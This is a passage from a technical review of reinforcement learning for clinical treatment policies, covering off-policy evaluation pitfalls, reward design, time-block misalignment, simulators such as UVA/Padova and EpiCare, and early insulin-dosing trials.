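Weighted importance sampling evaluates a policy of no treatment mainly on patients who went untreated, most of whom were not very ill. The method should correct for this by giving a large weight to any severely ill patient who received nothing. This correction fails when the records contain almost no such patients. Jeter and colleagues argue that the same flaw favours the AI Clinician. Suppose doctors give high doses to 100 dying patients and the policy recommends something else. The deaths lower the doctors' score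 but hardly affect the policy's, because those patients have almost no weight.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that their policy prescribed more vasopressors than the doctors did, so it could not have gained its high score by avoiding treatment. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy favoured doing nothing, but a weaker defence of the score, since the policy could still avoid difficult cases by recommending unusual doses. The scoring method had already ranked an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors.

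According to the reply's check on coverage, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, at most 5% had. If a patient passes through two of these 237 states in a row, the chance that the doctors follow both recommendations is at most about one in 400.

Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model can reproduce mortality under the care recorded in the data used to build it. It is little evidence about other care, because a model with a hidden confounder can reproduce past mortality and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors changed the doses.

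Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the AI Clinician using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended neither treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a small and unusual part of the data, and that one selected case proves little. These objections were right, so the attempt is better evidence of how such methods can fail than of how the original policy performs.

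Neither side thought the policy was ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing. Komorowski and two of his co-authors had joined Gottesman and others in publishing guidelines for the field in January 2019. The group recommended checking whether the program has all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate depends on, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future care. Even with a large database, the estimate may depend on very few patients because few received care that matches the policy, as in Gottesman and colleagues' own sepsis test.

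### Random doses that beat learned policies

The score for no treatment was a useful warning. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons systematically in *Position*, testing ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis records. Some came from reinforcement learning, including CQL and IQL, and one imitated the doctors. Others were deliberately naive, such as random doses, no drugs, or the maximum dose for everyone. The researchers ran 17,550 evaluations, using nine measures of performance, three rewards and 13 groups of patients.

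The rankings changed with the measure and the reward, and in some cases random dosing ranked above the learned policies. Either the learned policies were very poor or the measures were no use for telling good policies from bad ones.

Importance sampling can favour random dosing by luck. A random policy gives each of the 25 treatments a probability of 0.04. If doctors gave a patient three treatments in a row, each of which they chose only 1% of the time, the patient's weight is (0.04/0.01)³, or 64. If they chose each treatment half the time, the weight is (0.04/0.5)³, or about 0.0005. The first patient counts 125,000 times as much as the second. If a few patients with such unusual care happened to survive, random dosing looks excellent.

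Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies in every study, partly to check the evaluation method. If a policy of giving everyone the maximum dose scores higher than the doctors' actual decisions, researchers should not trust the same method when it scores a learned policy above them. A method that passes this check can still be wrong, because a confounder can distort a sensible policy's score without making an absurd policy look good.

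### Choosing the reward

Survival matters most to patients, but it gives a learning program little information. The program must learn which of up to 18 pairs of doses helped from a single result at the end of a stay. Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician for ignoring short-term results. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost immediately, but a program rewarded only for survival may not learn this.

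Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce survival. One of their examples is the ARDSNet trial of 2000, which compared two ways of ventilating patients with severely injured lungs. Patients on the gentler setting had worse oxygen levels at first, but 31% of them died, compared with 40% on the usual setting. A program rewarded for oxygen levels could have learned to prefer the usual setting, despite its higher death rate.

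Many researchers therefore combine survival with intermediate measurements. One reward that Luo and colleagues tested uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. For each block, the reward is

r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2, however large the change. The program also loses 0.025 points if the SOFA score is above zero and does not change. At the end, the program gains 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies.

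The weights have odd consequences. If lactate rises by 1 unit (a millimole per litre), the program loses 1.52 points, about as many as it would for a 12-point rise in the SOFA score, which is half of that score's range. The tanh function also creates a loophole. If lactate jumps by 3 units in one block, the program loses 1.99 points. If lactate then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three blocks, the program gains 4.57. Lactate is back where it started, but the program has gained a net 2.6 points. Four such cycles fit into 72 hours and add about 10 points, a third of the difference between survival and death.

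Another reward in the study uses the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals calculate from vital signs. The program loses between 0 and 1 point in each block, depending on how ill the patient is, and one more point if the patient dies. It therefore scores −3.6 for a patient who survives after a penalty of 0.2 in each of 18 blocks, but a better −2.8 for a patient who dies after a penalty of 0.6 in each of three blocks.

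Whether a program can exploit such loopholes depends on how the treatments affect patients. But researchers can find the loopholes before training by calculating the reward for a few imaginary patients. They can also ask doctors whether the resulting ranking makes sense.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the decisions in the records. The paper combines factors linked to mortality with indicators from treatment guidelines. Inferring the reward avoids choosing every weight by hand, but it assumes that doctors' decisions reveal the right priorities. If doctors habitually give too much fluid to improve blood pressure, the inferred reward may include that habit as a goal.

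### Treatment paired with the wrong moment

Even with a good reward, a program can learn the wrong lesson if the data put events in the wrong order. Shengpu Tang, Jenna Wiens and two colleagues described a common error of this kind in *Off by a beat* (2026).

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls to 50 at nine in the morning. A doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, so it averages 70 between eight and noon. The usual method pairs that average with the dose the patient received in those four hours. Another patient has a steady pressure of 70 and receives no drug. The program puts both patients in the same state, although the first was much sicker and is more likely to die. It may therefore learn that vasopressors harm patients with a pressure of 70.

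The pairing gives the program information from the future, because the average includes measurements made after the doctor chose the dose. A program in real use would not have those later measurements. At noon, it would have to choose the afternoon dose using the morning average.

According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that the team examined contained this mistake, including the team's own earlier work. The resulting policies would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of the states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy learned from the misaligned records left mortality unchanged, while one learned after the researchers corrected the timing reduced mortality by 8–10%.

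Testing on more records does not reveal the mistake if researchers prepare those records in the same way. Frost and colleagues conclude more generally that a policy can handle irregularly timed decisions badly and still look good on data converted to the same regular time blocks.

Luo and colleagues removed a related error from their data. Each patient's description had included the amount of fluid given in the current block, which is part of the action the program is supposed to choose.

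Researchers correct this by pairing the morning's measurements with the afternoon's dose. But a doctor who starts a vasopressor at three o'clock may be responding to a fall in blood pressure ten minutes earlier, which the morning's measurements don't show. The correction keeps measurements taken after the dose out of the program's input, but it also leaves out the reason for the dose, which can act as a confounder. Shorter time blocks reduce this problem but don't remove it. The simulated benefit is therefore good evidence that the timing matters, but weak evidence about how many real patients a corrected policy would save.

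### Diuretics once a day

The timing is easier to get right when doctors make a decision at a regular hour. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove more water and salt. Doctors use them when fluid in the lungs makes patients short of breath. The researchers started most blocks at six in the morning, just before doctors usually visit their patients, and paired each day's treatment with the previous day's measurements.

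The PROP-RL method chose only whether to give a diuretic on a given day. The researchers trained it on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested the resulting policy on 6,805 stays from 2019. A later year is a harder test than a random sample from the same years, because patients and medical practice may have changed.

As a precaution, the program avoided treatments that doctors were unlikely to choose and penalised those with uncertain results. The researchers chose the settings by dividing the older records into training and validation groups in ten ways and combining the results, because a single division could have favoured a setting by luck.

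The policy also left decisions to the doctors wherever neither choice seemed to affect the outcome much. Of the 60 states in the final model, it did this in 36, recommended the doctors' usual choice in 22, and clearly disagreed with them in only two. Among stays that included either of those two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% (95% interval for the reduction: 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points).

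This estimate is far more plausible than the AI Clinician's. Doctors can also investigate it directly, by examining the two kinds of patients and asking why colleagues treat them differently. The estimate still assumes that the 243 recorded features include every important reason for giving or withholding the drug. If doctors withheld diuretics from patients who looked especially frail, and that frailty was not recorded, the drug would appear to save lives even if it did nothing.

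### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, also concentrated on one decision. In septic shock, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. The study used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin.

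Researchers learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, divided into one-hour blocks. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. In the latter group, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were receiving a lower dose of norepinephrine than they were when doctors started it.

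Weighted importance sampling gave the rule a reward 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions. But the reward combined death with blood pressure, lactate, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose, so the difference cannot be converted into a number of lives. The researchers therefore compared deaths separately. For each hour, they recorded whether the doctor's decision matched the rule, and used weights to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were 19% lower when the decisions matched. If 41% of patients die when doctors' decisions differ from the rule, this corresponds to about 36% when they match.

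The adjustment makes this much better evidence than a plain comparison of matched and unmatched patients. The result is still only an association, because the adjustment can balance only the factors the researchers included. They had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess. Either could affect both the use of vasopressin and the chance of survival.

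Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated *E-values* to judge this risk. An E-value is the minimum strength with which a hidden cause would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the whole result. Death was common in this study, and the standard formula for common outcomes gives an E-value of about 1.5 for 19% lower odds of death. A hidden sign of severe illness could therefore explain the result if it raised the risk of death by half and were 1.5 times as common among patients whose treatment departed from the rule, which is entirely possible in intensive care.

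The researchers also looked for effects that should not exist. In one test, they checked whether following the rule affected the chance of dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block. A clear effect would have pointed to a fault in the analysis. But sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered blocks, so the test could miss hidden differences in severity. A better test would use an outcome that depends on severity but not on vasopressin.

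*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret such studies, criticizes the OVISS reward. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point when the norepinephrine dose fell, so repeated small gains could outweigh a death. Vasopressin also raises blood pressure, which allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, so the reward may favour vasopressin even if no additional patients survive. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights for all parts of the reward. Their comparison of deaths did not use the reward, but the reward had shaped the rule whose recommendations they compared.

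The guide also recommends trying discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7, because the researchers tested only 0.90 to 0.99, which it describes as strongly focused on the long term. This reasoning is doubtful with one-hour blocks. Even at 0.90, a death 24 hours later counts for only 8% of its full weight. At 0.5, a death six hours later counts for less than 2%, so it would have almost no effect on what the program learns.

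### Deciding what to test on patients

Some findings in these studies do not depend on any estimate of a policy's value. Doctors at the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals typically started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.14 at the California hospitals. Differences between the patients may explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that doctors disagree about when to start vasopressin. Such a disagreement can justify a randomized trial under Freedman's principle of clinical equipoise.

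The OVISS rule still needs to be tested in a trial, as an earlier trial of vasopressin shows. In 2016, Anthony Gordon, one of the AI Clinician's developers, and his colleagues reported VANISH, which compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine in 409 British patients with septic shock. About 31% died on vasopressin and 27% on norepinephrine. The trial was too small to rule out a death rate five percentage points lower or twelve points higher with vasopressin. VANISH does not refute the OVISS rule, because it used vasopressin as the first drug, whereas the rule adds it to norepinephrine.

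Records also help researchers decide how large a trial should be. OVISS suggests that mortality could fall from 41% to 36%, and a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. For the two states in which PROP-RL's recommendations differed from doctors' decisions, the same chance of detecting a fall from 3.8% to 2.2% would require about 1,800 patients in each group. The AI Clinician cannot be tested as clearly, because it can change two doses every four hours in any of 750 states. If a trial of the whole policy failed, researchers would not know which recommendations had been wrong.

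## Experiments on simulated patients

Researchers can test a treatment policy on *virtual patients* before a trial on real people. A virtual patient is a computer model of a patient's physiology that simulates the response to each treatment, so the policy's errors harm no one. The results are reliable only to the extent that the model responds as real patients do.

### How a virtual patient works

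The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, models type 1 diabetes. People with this disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues, so they must take it by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause seizures, coma or death within hours.

The simulator's equations keep an account of where glucose enters and leaves the blood. In simplified form, the account for each minute is

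change in blood glucose = (liver output + absorption from food − use by tissues − loss in urine) / V

V is the volume of fluid through which the glucose spreads. Suppose that, after a meal, the liver releases 2 milligrams of glucose per kilogram of body weight each minute and the gut absorbs 4, while the tissues use 3 and none is lost in the urine. The blood then gains 3 milligrams per kilogram each minute. If V is 2 decilitres per kilogram, blood glucose rises by 1.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute, or 15 mg/dL in ten minutes. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

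Other equations describe how food moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood, where it makes the liver release less glucose and the tissues use more. Because insulin takes time to arrive and keeps working for hours, a policy that adds more whenever glucose has not yet fallen can cause dangerously low glucose later, both in the simulator and in a person.

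All 300 virtual patients use the same equations but with different constants, such as how quickly the stomach empties and how strongly the body responds to insulin. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in one patient and by 25 in another, and both start at 200. Four units would bring the second patient down to 100, but that dose would probably kill the first without emergency treatment. A policy has to estimate a safe dose from each patient's readings.

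The FDA first accepted the simulator in place of animal studies in 2008, but human trials still have to follow.

### Why sepsis is harder to model

Glucose suits this kind of model because researchers can measure most of what the equations describe. They can give volunteers chemically labelled glucose to tell how much of the glucose in the blood came from a meal and how much from the liver. Sensors measure glucose every few minutes, so researchers can soon detect a wrong prediction. The treatment goal is also a glucose level, which the equations predict directly.

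Sepsis can start from many different infections, and it affects several organs at once. Equations can describe parts of the problem, such as how the heart and blood vessels determine blood pressure, but no known equations reliably predict how a dose of fluid or vasopressor changes a particular patient's chance of survival. Researchers therefore build most sepsis simulators by counting or fitting patterns in hospital records.

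Even the diabetes equations leave out some of what affects a patient's blood glucose, such as exercise, infections and wrongly counted carbohydrates. A simulated trial tests a policy against these only if someone has programmed them into the simulator.

### A trial of insulin policies

Most studies of hospital records convert decisions made at irregular times into regular time blocks. Frost and colleagues tested how this affects the learned policies, using 30 virtual patients from the diabetes simulator (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). They trained policies on 18 patients, used six to decide when to stop training, and kept six for the final test.

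An agent trained by trial and error in the simulator acted as the doctor. The researchers chose a version that had reached 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. Each decision set the rate of an insulin infusion and lasted for a random time between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers recorded 10 million ten-minute steps, about 190 years of treatment.

They then trained behavioural cloning, IQL and CQL on different versions of these records, 50 times for each combination. One version kept the original times. For this version, the algorithms move the value of each decision towards

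r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the number of ten-minute steps the decision lasted and r is the discounted reward collected during them. With γ at 0.99, the value of the next state counts for 99% after ten minutes and 89% after two hours. Another version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so an infusion that ran unchanged for an hour became six identical decisions. The rest averaged everything into blocks of two or four hours.

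| Records used for training | Policies compared with the simulated doctor |
|---|---|
| Original times | IQL and CQL substantially better |
| Ten-minute steps | IQL slightly better, the others no better |
| Two-hour blocks | None better |
| Four-hour blocks | All worse |

Policies learned from four-hour blocks, the length best known from sepsis studies, scored up to 60% lower than those learned from the original times. Cloning also did much worse when it learned from blocks, and nearly all of its test runs ended early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600.

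The usual check on records would not have revealed the failure. Frost and colleagues applied fitted Q-evaluation to each version of the data and compared its estimates with the policies' true performance in the simulator. The estimates were fairly accurate with the original times but 1.5 to 3 times too high with blocks, so policies that only matched the simulated doctor, or did worse, looked like large improvements. A hospital could have approved a trial based on such an estimate.

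The reward in this experiment penalizes a dangerous low and a moderate high about equally. A patient loses about 10 points for ten minutes at either 50 or 250 mg/dL, although 50 can quickly cause confusion and 250 is harmful mainly if it lasts. Ten minutes at an ideal glucose level earn about 51 points, enough to make up for 50 minutes at 50 mg/dL. The researchers also reported how long patients stayed in the target range and how many runs ended early, but neither measure distinguishes a moderate high from a dangerous low. Only policies learned from the original times improved consistently on both measures.

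### When cause and effect change places

The four-hour blocks did so much damage partly because they can reverse the order of events. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 140 between 8:00 and noon. It reaches 250 at 12:30, and the doctor increases the insulin at 12:45. The glucose then falls, but its average between noon and 4:00 is still 200. The record in blocks shows a glucose of 140, then more insulin, then a glucose of 200, so a program could learn that insulin raises blood glucose.

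Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 real patients on insulin infusions. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database used in many sepsis studies. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading led to more insulin, typically after 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading led to less, typically after eight. Grouping the data into time blocks reversed the order of more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more. Arithmetic gives a similar figure, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour block about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour block about 94% of the time.

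Averaging also hides dangerous readings. If a patient's hourly readings are 50, 120, 150 and 120, the block's average is a healthy 110, and the data given to the program don't show that the patient was in danger.

These reversals occur when each dose is paired with the measurements from the previous block, which is the correction that *Off by a beat* recommends. The reading that prompted the dose then appears in the data as a result of the dose. Frost and colleagues used the corrected pairing in their blocks, so the 60% loss occurred despite it. They did not test the uncorrected pairing, which may well be worse. With blocks this long, either pairing misrepresents many decisions, and keeping the actual times is the better remedy.

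How much a real treatment policy would lose is uncertain. The time until the next decision was random in the simulator, but doctors return sooner to patients who worry them, so real timing contains information that the simulated timing lacked. The virtual patients also had only a few measurements, which may have made each lost detail matter more. In other ways the test was easy. The agent that played the doctor used only information in the records, so there was no confounding, and the test had 190 years of insulin records from a single consistent doctor, which no hospital has.

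### Invented diseases

Blood glucose responds within hours, but many illnesses require a doctor to try one treatment after another over a longer period. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates this kind of care. It generates fictional diseases, each with several hidden states that produce overlapping symptoms. At each visit the agent sees the symptoms and chooses one of 16 treatments, but a treatment that works in one hidden state may fail in another. The agent earns points for remission and for controlling symptoms, and loses points for the cost of each treatment.

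The simulator includes a policy that represents standard care. It chooses treatments based on their average effectiveness and the patient's responses, and avoids those that would worsen a severe symptom, but it has no access to the hidden state. The researchers also simulated a trial that assigned treatments at random at every visit, with higher probabilities for treatments that work well on average.

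With 131,072 simulated trial patients for each of eight diseases, CQL, IQL and ordinary deep Q-learning all scored higher than standard care and caused fewer adverse events, and CQL did best.

The researchers then reduced the number of patients. Ordinary Q-learning needed the fewest patients to beat standard care, at 2,048. The largest real trial of this design had 2,876 patients, and most trials have hundreds. With fewer than 256 patients, ordinary Q-learning did worse than choosing treatments at random.

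It may seem surprising that a method without pessimism did so well. The reason is probably the random assignment, which gave the data good coverage. When Hargrave and colleagues trained on records of standard care for one of the diseases, the results changed completely:

| Method | Score after learning from the random trial | Score after learning from standard care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 77 | −60 |
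| CQL | 79 | 54 |
| IQL | 77 | 43 |
| Behavioural cloning | 24 | 42 |

When trained on standard-care data instead of trial data, ordinary Q-learning went from one of the best methods to by far the worst. CQL still improved on standard care, but IQL no longer did. Cloning was the only method in the table that did better with the standard-care data, because it copies the choices it is shown and the simulated doctor's were better than the trial's. Hospital records resemble the standard-care data in the right-hand column, so 2,048 patients is an optimistic figure for anyone who has only records.

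### Testing the usual estimates

A simulator can also test methods of off-policy evaluation, because researchers can compare each estimate with the policy's true score. Hargrave and colleagues tested five methods common in medical studies, using a further 131,072 patients. The table gives the typical error, in points, for three kinds of policy:

| Evaluation method | Cloning | IQL | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
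| Importance sampling | 2 | 37 | 38 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2 | 35 | 11 |
| Step-wise importance sampling | 2 | 38 | 56 |
| Weighted step-wise importance sampling | 7 | 31 | 47 |
| Regression model of returns | 12 | 47 | 106 |

For the disease in the earlier table, CQL's best score was 37 points above that of a policy cloned from standard care. Most of the estimation errors for IQL and CQL are at least about that large, so the estimates could make a valuable policy look useless, or the reverse. The evaluation methods worked well for cloning, which makes the same choices as the recorded policy and so least needs evaluating. Weighted importance sampling was much more accurate than the other methods for CQL but not for IQL, which a researcher with only records could not have known in advance.

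EpiCare does not show that every evaluation method fails, because the study did not test fitted Q-evaluation. That method ranked policies well on simulated sepsis patients in Tang and Wiens's comparison, and it was accurate in Frost and colleagues' experiment when the records kept their original times. Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than their fictional diseases, which would make their results an upper limit on what to hope for. This is reasonable but unproven, since they also acknowledge that other simulator settings might give more reliable estimates.

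### Noise, missing data and continuous time

*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected four simulators, for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, diabetes and sepsis. It added problems that doctors face every day, namely measurement errors, missing measurements and differences in how patients respond to drugs. The algorithms did worse with these problems added, by varying amounts, and some failed to learn a stable policy. Giving the algorithms earlier measurements did not consistently help.

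All these test environments move forward in fixed steps. *MedGym* (2026) instead lets any amount of time pass between decisions. Its central equation is

x(t + δt) = F(x, u, δt) + W

Here x is the patient's condition, u the treatment and δt the time until the next decision. F is a neural network trained to fit both clinical data and a set of equations for how the condition changes, and F can differ between patients. W is random variation, which grows with δt. Its standard deviation is twice as large after four hours as after one.

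Researchers can use this model to check what happens between measurements. A patient whose blood pressure is normal at noon and at four o'clock may have had a dangerous drop at two, which a simulator with four-hour steps would never show. The model's random variation is less realistic because it makes a sudden improvement as likely as an equally large sudden decline, whereas intensive-care patients can collapse far faster than they recover.

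### Patient models learned from records

MedGym's simulated patients can be built from intensive-care records, like those Choudhary and colleagues built for ICU-Sepsis. Such a model is a world model of a patient, in which an agent can practise without limit. RL-DITR, a system for dosing insulin in type 2 diabetes, also uses a patient model learned from records.

Unlimited practice on simulated patients adds no information about real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors judged severity at the bedside and did not record it. The recorded death rates were 33% on the high dose and 18% on the low dose, and a model fitted to those records predicts the same rates. If researchers then simulate a million patients on each dose, they get 33% and 18% again, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. But if everyone received the same dose, the true rates would be 22.5% on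 the high dose and 30% on the low dose, so the agent learns to prefer the worse dose with high statistical confidence.

Gaps in the records are a problem too, because an agent can exploit the model's wrong predictions about treatments that nobody received. The diabetes equations are less vulnerable to this because they still describe how glucose changes when a policy gives an unusual dose. A learned model doesn't include this physiology unless its designers add it. They can also penalise the agent for actions or situations that the records cover poorly, as Hafner and colleagues did in Minecraft.

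Researchers sometimes use the same model for both learning and testing. *EHR-MPC* (2026) uses a model of intensive-care patients, which it calls a digital twin, both to choose sepsis treatments by looking ahead and to evaluate those choices. This avoids the huge weights of importance sampling, because researchers can test the new policy on as many simulated patients as they like. In one test, the planner used a less accurate version of the twin than the one used to evaluate it. This checks whether the planner can tolerate some error in its model, but it cannot reveal errors that both versions learned from the records.

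Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, built a patient model from MIMIC-IV for a different purpose, simulating a health system. The patterns of past care may be enough for that as long as treatment stays roughly the same, but they are not enough for choosing a new treatment.

A good test of a learned model would be whether it predicts the result of a randomized trial that was not used to build it. For example, researchers could give simulated sepsis patients the two fluid strategies from the CLOVERS trial and check whether the model predicts almost no difference in deaths, as in the trial. If it predicted a large benefit from either strategy, it would be wrong about a treatment it is meant to help choose. Matching the death rate under ordinary care, as Komorowski and colleagues' model did, is a much weaker test.

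### Drug resistance and other questions without records

Some questions, such as how sparingly to use an antibiotic, are hard to study in any records. When doctors use an antibiotic heavily, bacteria become resistant to it, and it works less well for patients who fall ill years later. Suppose antibiotic A cures 90% of patients and B cures 80%, but A's cure rate drops by one percentage point for every month in which everyone receives it. If doctors consider only the present patient, they will give everyone A for ten months, until it is no better than B. Using A more sparingly might have preserved its advantage for future patients. A hospital cannot repeat the same years under a different policy, and comparing different periods is difficult because many other things change between them.

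*abx_amr_simulator* (Lee and Blumberg, 2026) provides a simulator for such questions. The user specifies the patients, how resistance to each antibiotic responds to its use, and how the reward balances present patients against future resistance. Researchers can then find the best prescribing policy under those assumptions. If resistance actually declined by half a point a month instead of one, the best policy could be quite different, so the results apply to a hospital only to the extent that the assumed resistance curves match what happens there.

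*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives up more realism. Its programs question artificial patients before deciding what to do. Each patient always gives the same answer to a given question, every finding is either present or absent, and fixed rules determine the right decision. The paper warns that its tasks are not a clinical validation and that a good score is no evidence that a policy is fit for patient care. But because the researchers know the correct decision in every case, they can see whether a program acts too early, asks needless questions, or improves its average score while getting worse at rare emergencies.

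### How far a good result can be trusted

A failure on virtual patients is often more informative than a success. If four-hour blocks make an insulin policy fail even when the patients are simple, nothing is hidden and the data are plentiful, researchers have good reason to distrust such blocks in harder problems. A success shows only that the policy can treat patients who follow the simulator's rules, which real patients may not do.

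Simulating more patients cannot close that gap. If 300 people chosen at random used an insulin policy and none had severe low blood sugar, researchers could be 95% confident that the risk was no more than about 1%. The same result in all 300 UVA/Padova patients would not justify that confidence, because the simulator's equations omit events such as a fever or a blocked pump. The simulator that predicted MonoRace's lap times but not its crashes had the same weakness, but its engineers could discover this by flying the drone.

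Early human trials of automated insulin dosing, which followed tests on virtual patients, took place in clinics for the same reason. Staff watched the participants' glucose closely and could give sugar within minutes if the algorithm was wrong.

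## Trials of learned policies on real patients

Few treatment policies learned from records have reached patients. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed tested a policy prospectively. One policy set insulin doses for type 2 diabetes, another controlled electrical brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and the third ran a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. None treated sepsis, the most popular subject in the field.

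All three teams had used data from local patients. By contrast, 36 of the 50 studies used versions of MIMIC, which comes from a single Boston hospital, and none of those 36 led to a prospective test. Researchers anywhere can apply for access to MIMIC and learn a policy from it, but they can test the policy on patients only if a hospital agrees to run the trial.

### From silent running to routine use

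Zhao describes a ladder of evidence for a policy, with six rungs. In the first four steps, researchers define the problem, check whether the records are adequate for studying it, estimate the policy's value and test how much that estimate depends on their assumptions. The last two steps are prospective testing and monitoring after launch.

Prospective testing can begin with *silent deployment*, in which the policy calculates recommendations from live patient data but no doctor sees them. This can expose practical faults. For example, a research database may list a laboratory result under the time the blood was drawn, while the hospital's computer receives it an hour later. A policy that relies on the result would have to produce its recommendation without it. But silent deployment can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because they still receive the treatment their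 doctors choose.

Next, doctors see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. New problems can appear at this stage. For example, doctors may ignore frequent alerts or accept bad advice. If the results are acceptable, researchers can compare the policy with ordinary care in a randomized trial.

Zhao recommends monitoring a policy after launch, including its decisions, patients' outcomes, data quality and how often doctors override its advice. A large change in any of these should lead to a review or a return to the old practice. The policy also changes the records that later policies will learn from. If doctors accept nearly every recommendation, new records will contain few examples of other treatments, so coverage will get worse.

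### An insulin policy learned from hospital records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took RL-DITR through several of these stages in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They built it from the records of 12,981 patients who had received insulin at two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021, and divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

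The system's patient model learned to predict a patient's glucose up to a day ahead. The researchers trained its policy by trial and error on this model, rewarding good glucose control. They also trained the policy to imitate the doctors so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range.

The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL, about a third of the width of the target range. If it predicted a glucose of 100, the real value could easily be 62, which is too low. Imitating the doctors was therefore an important safeguard against doses that worked only in the model.

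In the first tests, which used past patients, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average. This shows that the policy resembled the doctors, but not that it improved on them, since an exact copy would have had no error. An expert panel then chose doses for 40 patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a blinded comparison using patients from another hospital, the panel preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. These tests measured agreement with experts, and no patient received the program's doses.

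Doctors next reviewed its recommendations for 20 current patients. The adoption rate rose to 77.5% at a second review at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, which can come from familiarity with the advice as well as from its quality.

Finally, 16 patients received insulin under RL-DITR's guidance for five days, and their doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, while time below it stayed at just over 1%. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

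The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this improvement was due to RL-DITR. The patients' glucose would probably have fallen under any competent doctor. They had entered hospital because it was poorly controlled, and there they ate hospital meals while staff measured their glucose and adjusted their insulin every day.

### A randomized trial of a different system

A randomized trial seems to supply the missing comparison. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested iNCDSS, a program that also recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The paper shares its lead hospital and six authors with the RL-DITR study, but this overlap does not establish that the two studies tested the same system.

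The paper doesn't support that reading. Ying and colleagues trace iNCDSS to a separate study from 2023, do not cite the RL-DITR paper and never mention reinforcement learning. They also began screening patients in October 2021, almost nine months before RL-DITR's feasibility trial started. The two programs may have much in common, but the trial is evidence about machine-learned insulin advice in general and doesn't count as a randomized test of a reinforcement learning policy.

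Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior doctors with more than ten years' experience. Each day for five days, iNCDSS recommended doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed them on their morning rounds. Patients wore a sensor that measured glucose continuously, but doctors did not use its readings to choose doses.

The trial aimed to show that the program was not much worse than the senior doctors, a standard called *noninferiority*. The researchers first chose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, of six percentage points of time in range, or 86 minutes a day. The program would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (program minus doctors) lay above −6 percentage points.

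The margin also determines how many patients the trial needs. For an 80% chance of passing if the two treatments are equally good, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / margin²

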